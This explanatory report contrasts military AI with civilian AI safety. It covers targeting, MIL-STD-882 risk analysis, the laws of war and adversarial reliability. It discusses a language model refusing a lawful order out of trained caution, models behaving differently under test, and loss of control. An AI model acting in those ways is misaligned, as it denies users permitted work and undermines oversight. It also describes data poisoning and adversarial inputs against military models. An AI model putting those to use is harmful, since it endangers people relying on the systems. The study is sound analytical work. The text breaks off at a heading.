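# AI for International Peace and Security: How Military AI Research Differs from Civilian AI Safety, and What a Research Agenda Would Need

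## Military AI, civilian AI safety and international security

AI in the military domain means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from scheduling truck repairs to proposing bombing targets. Weapons are the best-known example. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) also cover command and control, intelligence, logistics, training and office work, and they point out that many of these uses involve neither weapons nor lethal force.

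Countries differ in what they count as military. Some armies only fight, while others also guard borders and power plants, help the police, or deliver medicine after a flood. Armies can use the same surveillance software for all of these tasks, but the law of war applies only in armed conflict. A counter-piracy or counter-terrorism operation may become an armed conflict as the violence grows.

### What armed forces use AI for

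Armies collect far more images, intercepted messages and sensor readings than their analysts can review, so software that sorts this material has an obvious use in intelligence work. The American magazine Mother Jones reported in November 2026 that the Israeli military had used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets in real time between 7 October 2023 and the end of 2025. Even 200,000 targets over those 816 days would average about 245 a day. The reported total counts detections and does not show how many led to a strike.

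A decision-support system goes further by analysing data and proposing targets, assessments or plans to a human, who decides. A commander might set limits on area, time and tolerable civilian harm, and the software then works through the options. According to Mother Jones, the Pentagon uses AI tools in the US-Israeli war against Iran, including Claude, a large language model from Anthropic. The magazine does not specify what Claude is used for, so its report is stronger evidence that a commercial model is being used in war than that it is being used for decision support.

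Command and control is how commanders follow events and direct their forces. AI can gather live data for them and suggest courses of action faster than a human staff can. In logistics, it can predict engine failures, route convoys and allocate spare parts, often with software similar to that used by civilian haulage firms. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe both fields by type of use, without naming an army or giving a date, so it is hard to judge how far militaries have put these uses into practice.

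AI use in cyber operations is better documented. Defenders use AI to monitor networks and respond to intrusions, while attackers use it to find weaknesses and write malicious code. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their operations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. However, "state-associated" is a loose term and does not establish that a military unit carried out a given attack.

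An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine come close to this, because their software takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. If an operator has already picked the target, such a drone steers itself but does not select the target. States disagree about the definition. India, Japan and Singapore want it to require that the weapon identify, select and engage a target, as Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Most other states hold that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and worry that adding "identify" would reduce the range of weapons under discussion. Casualty figures seldom show how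 much autonomy matters. For example, drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties that the UN counted in Sudan in the first half of 2026, but only some of those drones were even semi-autonomous.

Less public evidence exists about AI in nuclear early warning, the satellites and radars that detect missile launches, than about its other military uses. Early warning is part of nuclear command, control and communications, and Persi Paoli and colleagues concede that secrecy and complexity make any detailed account of AI in these systems partly speculative. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to introduce AI into nuclear decision-making. Those declarations leave room for AI in early warning, because a program that sorts radar signals influences decisions but doesn't make them.

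### How a trained model produces an output

Most of the systems above use machine learning, in which a program learns a task, such as telling a tank from a tractor, from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Developers build a neural network, made of layers of simple arithmetic units. The connections between units have adjustable strengths called weights. During training, the network receives examples, such as labelled aerial photographs, and predicts a label for each one. A training algorithm compares the prediction with the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and the later layers respond to whole objects.

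The trained network assigns scores to a new photograph, perhaps 0.91 for "tank" and 0.06 for "tractor". These scores reflect how closely the photograph resembles its training images, and the network has no independent way to check whether a tank is there.

A system of this kind is narrow: it does one task. A general-purpose model can serve many uses that its developer did not specify, and large language models are the main example. Developers first train such a model on an immense body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They then refine it, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. When someone types a question, the model computes a score for every token it knows, the software converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. The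 usual conversion is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T, the "temperature", is a setting that makes the draw more or less adventurous.

Suppose that only three words could follow "the vehicle on the road is a", with scores of 2 for "truck", 1 for "tank" and 0 for "tractor". At T = 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so if the same question is asked repeatedly, the answer will be "tank" about 24% of the time. At T = 0.5, this falls to about 12%. An operator can also set the software to always choose the top-scoring word. This makes the output more consistent but no more accurate, because the percentages measure how well each word continues the sentence, not how likely it is that a truck is on the road.

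A language model's outputs are probabilistic, and Bengio and colleagues list inconsistent answers to identical inputs and fluent false statements among the weaknesses of current systems. Developers now connect models to browsers, files and other programs. The resulting agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, and a small early mistake can cause the rest of the task to fail.

### Civilian AI safety and international security

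Civilian AI safety is research and practice meant to prevent non-military AI systems from causing harm. Its concerns fall roughly under error, misuse and loss of control.

AI errors include invented facts, faulty code and bad advice. Existing techniques lower the failure rate, but Bengio and colleagues judge that it remains too high for many high-stakes settings. Tests before release are also a poor guide to how models behave afterwards, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

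Misuse occurs when a person uses a working system for harmful purposes, such as fraud, cyberattacks or developing biological weapons. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons.

Loss of control refers to AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the same authors wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The tone had changed by July, when *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as a major practical challenge to safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the document.

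International peace and security, a phrase from the United Nations Charter, concerns relations between states, including whether they go to war, how far a war spreads and whether they arm against one another. An AI system can work exactly as its user wishes and serve its army well, yet still bring two states closer to war. Persi Paoli and colleagues list miscalculation, unintended escalation, arms racing and the spread of the technology to armed groups among the dangers. All of these can happen without a malfunction. Civilian systems can also threaten international peace, so Bruun and colleagues treat military AI and the security risks of civilian AI as separate parts of the subject.

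People in AI safety saw this class of problem early but set it aside. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on deliberate attacks by individuals and organisations, excluded threats that arise from the interaction of parties who mean no harm, such as "conflicts spiraling out of control due to the use of ever-faster autonomous weapons". It described these threats as real, important and urgent, but beyond its scope. That choice was reasonable for a report on malicious use, but eight years later it looks typical of the field.

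### Three rules of war

Armed forces do not operate in a legal vacuum. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, has three core rules on attacks, which states wrote down in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions in 1977:

- Distinction: the parties must at all times tell civilians from fighters and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives.
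- Proportionality: they may not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect from it would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify a target, choosing means that limit the harm, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

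The International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of this law, regards all three as customary law, which also binds states that never joined the Protocol, such as the United States and Israel.

AI can make each rule easier or harder to follow. A vision system trained on images in which most fighters are men may mistake a civilian man for a fighter, which is a failure of distinction. But Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that software could combine blast radius, population density and time of day to inform a proportionality assessment, or propose tactics that put fewer civilians at risk. A commander could use those data to estimate the expected harm, but not to decide how much harm attacking a bridge or a headquarters would justify, which the proportionality rule also requires.

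### Where civilian governance stops

The main civilian rules for AI explicitly exclude military use. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive of them, does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, which quotes this clause from Article 2(3), adds that national security is hard to separate from public security in practice. Armies that also do police work are a clear example. The quoted wording dates from 2024, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since amended the Act to simplify its implementation.

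The reasons for the exclusion are constitutional. According to *Recital 24* of the Act, the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and public international law governs defence. The recital also excludes a civilian system that someone later uses for a military purpose. A company that sells a general-purpose model to hospitals and to an army therefore has duties under the Act for its civilian business but not for the army's use of the model.

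The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in 2024. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) sets out two exemptions. A state "is not required to apply this Framework Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, though it must still respect international law, including human rights treaties. The convention also excludes defence, because "matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope" of the organisation under its statute. The drafters added that international law continues to cover AI for defence. Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law was concerned about the treaty's exceptions and called its principles and obligations "overbroad and fraught with caveats" in a comment published by SecurityWeek.

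Scientific reviews have no such constitutional limits, but the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and the full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) both excluded military applications of narrow AI, on the ground that such topics "are covered in other fora". The 2026 edition's statement of scope does not repeat this exclusion, but it limits the work to general-purpose AI and to "risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities". The table of contents lists no section on military use, though it does list cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks, which matter a good deal to international security.

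The scope statement of the Singapore Consensus also does not mention armed forces. Bengio and colleagues "focus primarily on general-purpose AI", put policy research "out of scope", and exclude "narrow systems such as self-driving cars". By the same logic, the target tracker in a drone would be excluded. A language model that helps military staff plan would be in scope as a technology, but the effect of that planning on a rival state would not count as a technical safety question. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November 2026, is more explicit. It recognises military applications as an important part of AI safety governance but "does not examine" them.

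Each exclusion is defensible on its own, but together they make sense only if the other forums cover what is left out, and until recently those forums dealt almost only with autonomous weapons. Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus, have gone on for more than a decade. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, nearly 100 countries pressed for quick adoption of binding rules; the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The members gave themselves two more years to develop proposals, which Mother Jones notes may turn out to be optional. Decision support, logistics and early warning have received even less attention, although the UN General Assembly widened the discussion beyond weapons in late 2024.

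Which risks of military AI are distinct, in that methods built for chatbots and self-driving cars would miss them, and who studies those risks if most civilian safety researchers do not? The harder question is whether such research could change how armed forces use AI, when each has rivals to fear and good reasons to keep its failures secret.

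## What "safe" means for a system built for war

Civilian engineers call a product safe when it is unlikely to hurt anyone. Armies buy weapons to hurt people and destroy things, so they need a narrower meaning. In practice, the word has at least four meanings in debates about military AI:

- No harm to the user's own side: shells do not explode in the barrel, and drones do not attack the troops who launched them.
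- No unlawful harm to others: attacks respect distinction, proportionality and precautions.
- Obedience to the chain of command: the system does what authorised people order and nothing else.
- No danger to peace between states: neither the system's use nor its existence pushes rivals towards war.

A weapon can satisfy one of these and fail another. An accurate missile might never endanger its crew, launch only on orders and hit only military targets. But if it can reach a rival's nuclear command posts within minutes, the rival has a reason to strike first in a crisis. An old landmine that goes off under the army's own recruits is dangerous to its owners but matters little to foreign governments.

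### Three test cases

Suppose a crew programs a guided bomb with the coordinates of a barracks, and the bomb lands within a metre of them. The soldiers left months ago, and a clinic now occupies the building. Every component worked, the crew is unharmed, and the bomb went where the crew sent it. The crew may even have acted lawfully, because people can do everything feasible to verify a target and still be wrong.

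A strike's effect on peace depends on who is in the building it hits. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The bombs worked, but the strike caused a crisis between two nuclear powers. If a decision-support system supplies the coordinates, such an error may come from outdated data, which testing the bomb will not reveal.

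In the next case, an officer asks a language model to plan a strike on an ammunition depot, which is a lawful target. The model declines because its developer trained it not to help with violence. A civilian developer might count the refusal as a success, but it could be deadly for a unit under fire from shells supplied from that depot. The refusal may also be unpredictable, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The same request might succeed nine times and fail the tenth.

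Now suppose the officer asks for the home addresses of enemy commanders' families, in order to bomb them, and the model produces the list exactly as instructed. A soldier has a legal duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but the law places no such duty on software, and responsibility stays with the people who gave the order and carried it out. An army that replaces forty analysts with one officer and a model also loses forty people who might have refused such an order.

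| Case | Own side unharmed | No unlawful harm | Obedient | No danger to peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb hits the wrong building as programmed | Yes | Depends on the precautions taken | Yes | Depends on whose building it was |
| Model refuses a lawful order | Doubtful | Yes | No | Usually |
| Model carries out an unlawful order | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful |

Civilian researchers use "alignment" to mean making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend. The cases raise the question of whose goals the system should pursue. If it follows the officer using it, it will compile the list of families. If it follows its developer, a private company gains a veto over lawful operations, which is one reason the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon matters to others besides the two parties. A government has a better claim to be obeyed than either, but governments also give unlawful orders.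 Software cannot simply follow the law either, because the proportionality rule leaves a judgement to the commander.

The most workable approach is probably for the system to follow the commander's intention, within limits that the state has set in advance and lawyers have checked. When an order comes close to those limits, the system could delay it rather than refuse it, record the request and pass it to a second person, such as a legal adviser. This would be too slow against a missile that arrives in thirty seconds, and it would not help if the state set unlawful limits. It would not protect peace either, because a rival reacts to what a system can do and rarely knows whose intentions it follows.

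### MIL-STD-882, step by step

Engineers have a long-established procedure for the first of the four meanings, harm to one's own side. In system safety, they identify hazards, estimate their severity and probability, and reduce them to an accepted level. The American military standard for this is MIL-STD-882. Its current edition is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known as 882E, as revised by Change 1 in September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A Department of the Air Force (2026) supplement dated 1 May still cites 882E. *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), a conference presentation on the revision, lists no change to the risk tables, so the 2012 figures should still apply.

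The procedure begins with a plan and a hazard log, which the contractor and the government share. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, which is an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage. Engineers look for hazards in the system's hardware and software, in how people operate it, and in the surroundings where they will use it.

They then place each hazard in one of four severity classes. "Catastrophic" covers death, permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. "Critical" covers permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. "Marginal" covers at least one lost working day or a loss of at least $100,000, and "Negligible" covers anything less. Each class also has a threshold for environmental damage.

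Next comes the probability level, from A to E. A "Frequent" mishap is likely to occur often in the life of one item, such as a single drone, while an "Improbable" one is so unlikely that engineers may assume it will never happen to that item. A sixth level, F, is for hazards that a change of design has removed altogether. No amount of training or warning can move a hazard to F. The two ratings together give a risk level:

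| Severity | A: Frequent | B: Probable | C: Occasional | D: Remote | E: Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | High | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Critical | High | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Marginal | Serious | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Negligible | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

The engineers then try to reduce the risk, following a fixed order of preference. Ideally, they choose a design without the hazard. If they cannot, the next options are, in order, to alter the design to make a mishap rarer or milder, add a safety device, or add a warning. The last resort is to rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment. The engineers then put the chosen measures in place and check that they work.

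Some risk usually remains, and a designated official must formally accept it before the program exposes anyone to it. If the risk is High or Serious, a representative of the future users must also agree in writing. After the system enters service, the program office keeps the log up to date, and a hazard may need a new decision if new evidence emerges. The Department sets no upper limit on acceptable risk, which it defines as the risk that the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation".

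### An AI hazard in the matrix

An armed drone's recognition software might sometimes mistake a friendly truck for an enemy one. The possible mishap is a strike on friendly troops, so the severity is Catastrophic. If tests suggest one such strike in 50,000 sorties, and a drone flies 200 sorties in its life, the lifetime probability for one drone is about 200/50,000, or 0.4%. In a fleet of 5,000 drones, that would mean about 20 strikes on friendly troops.

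The main text of the 2012 edition gives a number for only one probability level, Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Slides from a 2005 conference of the NDIA, an American defence-industry association, put Remote between one in a million and one in a thousand (0.1%) for an individual item. Those figures come from the previous edition, 882D, and are used here only as an illustration. The drone's probability of 0.4% is above the Remote range, and any Catastrophic hazard above that range is rated High risk.

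The program now fits friendly vehicles with transponders and adds a lock that stops the drone from firing at any vehicle whose transponder responds. If this makes mistaken strikes a hundred times rarer, the lifetime probability falls to 0.004%, which is Remote, and the risk becomes Serious. Making them another forty times rarer would bring the probability to the edge of Improbable, where the risk is Medium. The risk can never become Low, because the matrix has no Low entry for a hazard that can kill.

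Showing that the rate is that small is much harder. If the probability of a mistaken strike on one sortie is p, the probability of n sorties without one is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np). To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need that probability to be no more than 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p. For a drone that flies 200 sorties in its life, testers would need about 600,000 sorties without a mistaken strike to claim "no worse than Remote", and about 600 million to claim "Improbable". The tests would also have to resemble the next war, including an enemy who tries to fool the software.

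The Department recognised part of this problem in 2012, when it told programs that the probability of a software failure is difficult to determine and "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers therefore assess software by combining the severity of a possible accident with how much control the software has. If someone could die and the drone can fire before anyone has time to intervene, the program must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. The same applies if independent safeguards have time to intervene. If a person must complete every firing command and there are several independent safeguards, the program may skip the code analysis. If the software only informs a decision, the program may skip the design analysis as well.

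The choice of category therefore decides how closely anyone examines a targeting aid. An official who assumes the operator will catch the aid's errors can ask for less work, even if operators approve almost everything. If a program leaves the required work undone, it must record the software's contribution to risk at the level set for that category, which is High for the most demanding one. The program manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal acceptance of the risk.

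The 2012 edition's search for hazards included effects on "the public", but its foreword listed only personnel, equipment and property as things to protect. Change 1 added the risk of civilian harm to that list. Under the change, programs should also identify civilian-harm requirements and write them into their specifications. According to Hales, these additions followed a 2022 Pentagon action plan, which called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. Hales does not list those features among the changes.

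The standard covers a system's obedience only where disobedience would cause a mishap, and it has no category for danger to peace. An accident that kills one mechanic gets the same rating, Catastrophic, as one that starts a war.

Specialists also see weaknesses in the standard. According to later NDIA slides, a working group had found 62 gaps in 882E by 2024 and was considering a new edition, 882F. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the standard gives little guidance on which precautions suit which level of risk, and proposes borrowing from ISO 26262, a safety standard for civilian cars. Better records of failures would help too. In May 2026 a US House subcommittee proposed a Pentagon program to report and track AI incidents. Many details remain vague, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026).

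### Responsible AI and AI assurance

An official's signature shows that someone has accepted a risk, but not what the system should do or how well it does it. *Benchmark II* (Afina and Mannsperger, 2026) summarises a talk at a UNIDIR conference in March 2025 in which Kerstin Vignard and Jane Pinelis of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory separated these two questions. Responsible AI is a set of norms that specify the requirements a system should meet and the obligations of the people who design, test, buy, use and retire it. AI assurance is the process of measuring how far a system meets stated requirements and communicating the result.

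For the drone, responsible AI might supply the requirement that it must not fire on friendly vehicles or civilian cars, and name the officer who answers for it. Assurance would supply the trials and error rates needed to check that requirement. Without responsible AI, testers could measure anything, and a system might get an excellent score for how reliably it finds every man of fighting age in a town.

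Vignard and Pinelis also prefer "trustworthy" to "trusted". Trust is a feeling with hundreds of definitions. A trustworthy system, when used correctly, reliably does what it should and avoids what it should not. Testers can gather evidence for that, but the evidence applies only to the setting they tested, so a drone that performs well in a desert needs a new assurance case for a city.

Afina and Mannsperger report that the defence version of responsible AI puts less weight on societal well-being, privacy and explainability, and more on reliability, safety and governability, which broadly means that people can control the system and switch it off. They find these changes defensible because the legal and operational setting is different. For example, an army cannot realistically promise privacy to the enemy units it watches.

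Explainability is harder to give up. Elsewhere in *Benchmark II*, Afina and Mannsperger describe it as a precondition for accountability, because investigators cannot establish who was at fault if they cannot reconstruct why a system proposed a target. A defence ministry that puts less weight on explainability therefore makes its own inquiries harder. This is easy to miss because a ministry and a civilian company can both endorse "responsible AI" while having different requirements in mind.

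### The "safety revisionism" argument

A more serious charge is that the loose vocabulary has made military AI more dangerous. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations replaced the terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones, and so lowered the standard that military systems have to meet. They call this "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. Some parts of their argument are stronger than others.

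Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power, argued that society has to decide how much risk it will tolerate before engineers can judge whether a system is safe enough. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk that people accept in daily life. He thought that technical experts in a democracy should calculate risks and let others decide which to accept. AI has no comparable limit, so its developers in effect set their own.

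The principle is sound, but the history is less democratic than Khlaaf and West suggest, at least for weapons. According to the 2005 NDIA slides, the probability figures in MIL-STD-882 were "done by committee". The figure of one in a million came from the munitions world and was attractive because it "seemed 'unapproachable'". Officials inside the Department, not voters, accept the risks. Khlaaf and West report that Starr thought military organisations, like autocracies, put the institution's welfare above the risk to individuals. A publicly debated limit for military AI may be a good idea, but it would be largely new.

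Khlaaf and West are more convincing when they show that the terms have changed meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The acceptable level of risk is set first, and the case shows that the system meets it. They object that in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a safety case helps to set that level. Other developers promise that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without giving a probability or defining the term. By contrast, industrial engineers who claim the highest "safety integrity level" commit to a protective function that fails at most once in 10,000 demands.

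The meaning of "red-teaming" has also changed. In cybersecurity, it is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers usually use the term for attempts to provoke harmful answers from a model. These attempts can find faults, but nobody can tell which faults matter unless the model's use is defined.

Khlaaf and West are less convincing when they dismiss alignment as a matter of "intent" and treat a model's ability to act on its own as speculative. Refusing a lawful order and obeying an unlawful one are both failures of intent, and an army needs to know about both. The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus treated behaviour that undermines human control as a practical problem for safety testing. Hazard analysis should cover it too. Khlaaf and West's own definition of safety leaves room for this, since it includes harm that arises from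 "the system intent itself".

One objection to the proposed return to established methods is that they assume behaviour that engineers can specify. Engineers can test a braking system against its written specification, but a tank recogniser trained on examples has no such specification. MIL-STD-882 requires an analysis of the code for the most dangerous software, but a neural network's code is a few pages of arithmetic, and the network's behaviour depends on millions of weights that no inspector can read.

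Khlaaf and West would answer that engineers should specify the use instead of the model. Aviation regulators certify a particular type of aircraft against particular requirements and have no test for "vehicles in general". Similarly, a good score on puzzles or exam questions reveals little about whether a model can translate intercepted Arabic. This is a strong argument against relying on general benchmarks as evidence for a military purchase. It does not solve the problem for the narrow tank recogniser, whose use is already clear. For that system, engineers can keep the old limits and the formal acceptance of risk, but they need new kinds of evidence. Khlaaf and West accept that safety engineers adapt their methods to new technology.

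The weakest part of the argument is the claim that looser words lead to lower military standards. Khlaaf and West point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was meant to work out how to evaluate generative AI for defence. It chose to evaluate general capabilities, and ended with the creation of a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They also cite Israel's use of poorly tested systems in Gaza. One program estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile-phone data, but did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had no phone.

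These cases show that armed forces have used weak evidence, but not that the vocabulary of AI companies was the reason. An army in a hurry can field a bad system without relying on a company's safety framework, and MIL-STD-882 has always let an official accept a High risk. The standard also remains in force. Settling the matter would require knowing whether the Pentagon's language-model projects were assessed under it, which Khlaaf and West do not document project by project.

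They also reject the argument that competition with China leaves no time for careful testing. Commercial models give attackers new ways in, for example through tampered training data, so an army that rushes may weaken itself. The best reply is that delay also causes deaths. While engineers gather evidence, soldiers clear mines by hand and tired analysts mistake one building for another. If a tool makes half as many mistakes as they do, another year of testing means more people are hurt or killed by mistakes the tool would have avoided.

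Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a benchmark because, they argue, AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A tool with a lower average error rate than human analysts might make the same mistake at a hundred sites in one night, which no group of analysts would do. That is a good reason to look beyond averages, but the human error rate still matters. The Department's definition of system safety includes balancing risk against operational effectiveness, time and cost.

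The argument from delay therefore needs separate figures for each use. An interceptor that stops incoming rockets may save lives on its first day, and its errors are comparatively easy to count. The benefit of software that proposes more targets per hour is much less clear. Its supporters would have to show that the extra speed spares more people than the extra errors kill. Khlaaf and West report that claims that such systems reduce civilian casualties are contradictory, and that the systems are largely untested.

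## Reliability when an enemy is trying to make the system fail

An enemy who finds a situation in which a recognition system fails will recreate it as often as possible. A hazard analysis doesn't account for this, because it gives each mishap a probability as if failures came by chance, which is more or less true of worn bearings and lightning strikes. A drone that misreads one scene in 10,000 will do very well in trials but fail repeatedly against an army that has learned to stage that scene.

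### Why war is a hard setting for machine learning

Armies have little of the data they need to train models. Nobody has photographs of the vehicle an enemy will field next year, and ministries classify much of what they recorded in past operations. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that a system may respond unpredictably to a scenario absent from its training data. Fighting produces new data, which eases the shortage for armies at war, while armies at peace have to use old or simulated data. The Ukrainian authorities let companies train models on selected battlefield data inside a protected military environment, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

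Even good training data go out of date. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. In war, smoke, rubble, new camouflage and new tactics cause it, as well as the seasons. Some Ukrainian drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below them with stored satellite images, according to the ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The ground can stop matching those images when snow hides the roads or when war changes the landscape, as it did in 2023 when the destruction of the Kakhovka dam emptied a reservoir more than 200 km long.

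The enemy also adapts to the system itself. The clearest figure concerns Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation and contains no AI. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a field study for the French institute Ifri, reports that Russian electronic warfare cut the shell's accuracy from 70% to 6% at the height of Ukraine's 2023 offensive. The figure comes from an interview with outside experts, not from a published trial, so the exact numbers are uncertain. Still, a peacetime test could have measured the 70% correctly and been useless for predicting the shell's accuracy under electronic attack.

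Developers of military AI may have no recording of the failures they most need to study. A one-way drone destroys its own camera when it hits, and jamming may cut the video before that. In November 2024 a developer of targeting software told The Christian Science Monitor that his company could not always confirm strikes visually because of heavy electronic warfare around valuable targets. By contrast, a company that runs a photo-sorting app can see many of its errors in logs and complaints, send out a correction overnight, and withdraw it if it makes things worse. Civilian products have enemies too, but a bank can watch every transaction and freeze a fraudster's account.

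Some military systems come closer to the civilian pattern. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, listens for drones and missiles. CSIS reports that when a new type of weapon appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, and then updates every station remotely. The team can do this because the stations are on friendly ground and stay connected. Even a week may be slow for towns that the new weapon attacks in the meantime.

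### Three kinds of testing

Afina and Mannsperger summarise a conference talk by Ben Fawcett of Advai, a company that tests AI systems, which divided technical validation into three parts:

- Reliability testing checks whether a system reaches the performance its makers claim.
- Robustness testing checks whether it keeps acceptable performance on inputs that differ from its training data.
- Security testing checks how well it resists people who deliberately exploit its weaknesses.

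The distinction is sound, although Advai sells testing and helped to fund the conference, so it has an interest in armies doing more testing. A tank recogniser might meet its advertised accuracy on thousands of summer photographs and then fail in the first snow. Its developers could add images of snow, fog and darkness until it works in all of them, and it might still fail when someone paints a particular pattern on a turret, because weather doesn't produce that pattern.

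A secure system is not necessarily reliable either. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, basic guidance kits follow an area of contrast in the image and need no training. They therefore have no training data for an enemy to corrupt, but they may lose a dark vehicle as soon as it drives under trees.

Improving one quality of a system can even damage another. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning improves the European score. Performance in tropical terrain may drop, even though the training data included it, and the developers don't notice because they don't test there. The underlying problem, known as brittleness, is well documented in civilian AI.

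### Deceiving a model

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong answer. An image model combines evidence from many pixels and may rely on patterns that people don't use, so many changes, each too slight for a person to notice, can together change the label it gives. Markings on a real object can have the same effect. The EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, illustrated this in a 2018 white paper for the defence community with a model turtle whose markings led vision software to classify it as a rifle. The EFF advised armies to avoid machine learning wherever an enemy could influence the input, until researchers understood the attacks better. In war, this advice would apply to almost every camera pointed at the enemy.

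Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker gets false or misleading examples into the training data so that the model learns the wrong things. A poisoned model may pass ordinary tests and fail only on the inputs the attacker cares about. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train some of their models on open material from social media. An attacker could plant false examples there, though that alone isn't evidence that anyone has.

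Live reports from the public have a similar weakness. Ukrainian civilians use an app called ePPO to report missiles and drones, and its software estimates the flight paths. Users must first prove their identity through a government app. This requirement won't stop a determined enemy agent, but it makes it much harder to submit false reports in large numbers.

Afina and Mannsperger point out that an attacker may aim to make commanders doubt the system. Such an attack can succeed without breaking it. A battery commander who has had two false alarms in one night may wait for confirmation before acting on the next alarm, and the attacker may have wanted only that delay of a few minutes.

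Sources conflict on whether AI can recognise decoys. CSIS claims in its summary that AI counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but later lists both among the main problems for target recognition. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, writes that Ukrainian decoys routinely fool Russian operators and that machine vision has proven "even easier to deceive". These claims may be compatible, because a model trained on many inflatable tanks can probably recognise another one but may still mistake a wooden one for a real tank. A fair test would use decoys that the developers had never seen.

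DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called *SABER* on the security of battlefield AI. Its web page states that researchers have shown since 2014 that they can manipulate AI by controlling its inputs, but mostly in conditions far tidier than a battlefield's. The operational risks therefore "remain largely unknown". Dust, distance and a bad viewing angle may spoil an attack that worked in the laboratory, but an enemy may also combine several weak attacks into a strong one.

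SABER is meant to find out by building a red team and letting it attack autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme in four stages with repeated exercises. According to AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, the first four months are for planning, and the next nine include four exercises that set baselines for attackers and defenders. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the full programme could hardly end before mid-2027. The design is better than a single demonstration because the attackers can try again after the defenders respond. DARPA's announcements contain no results.

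### When most objects are not targets

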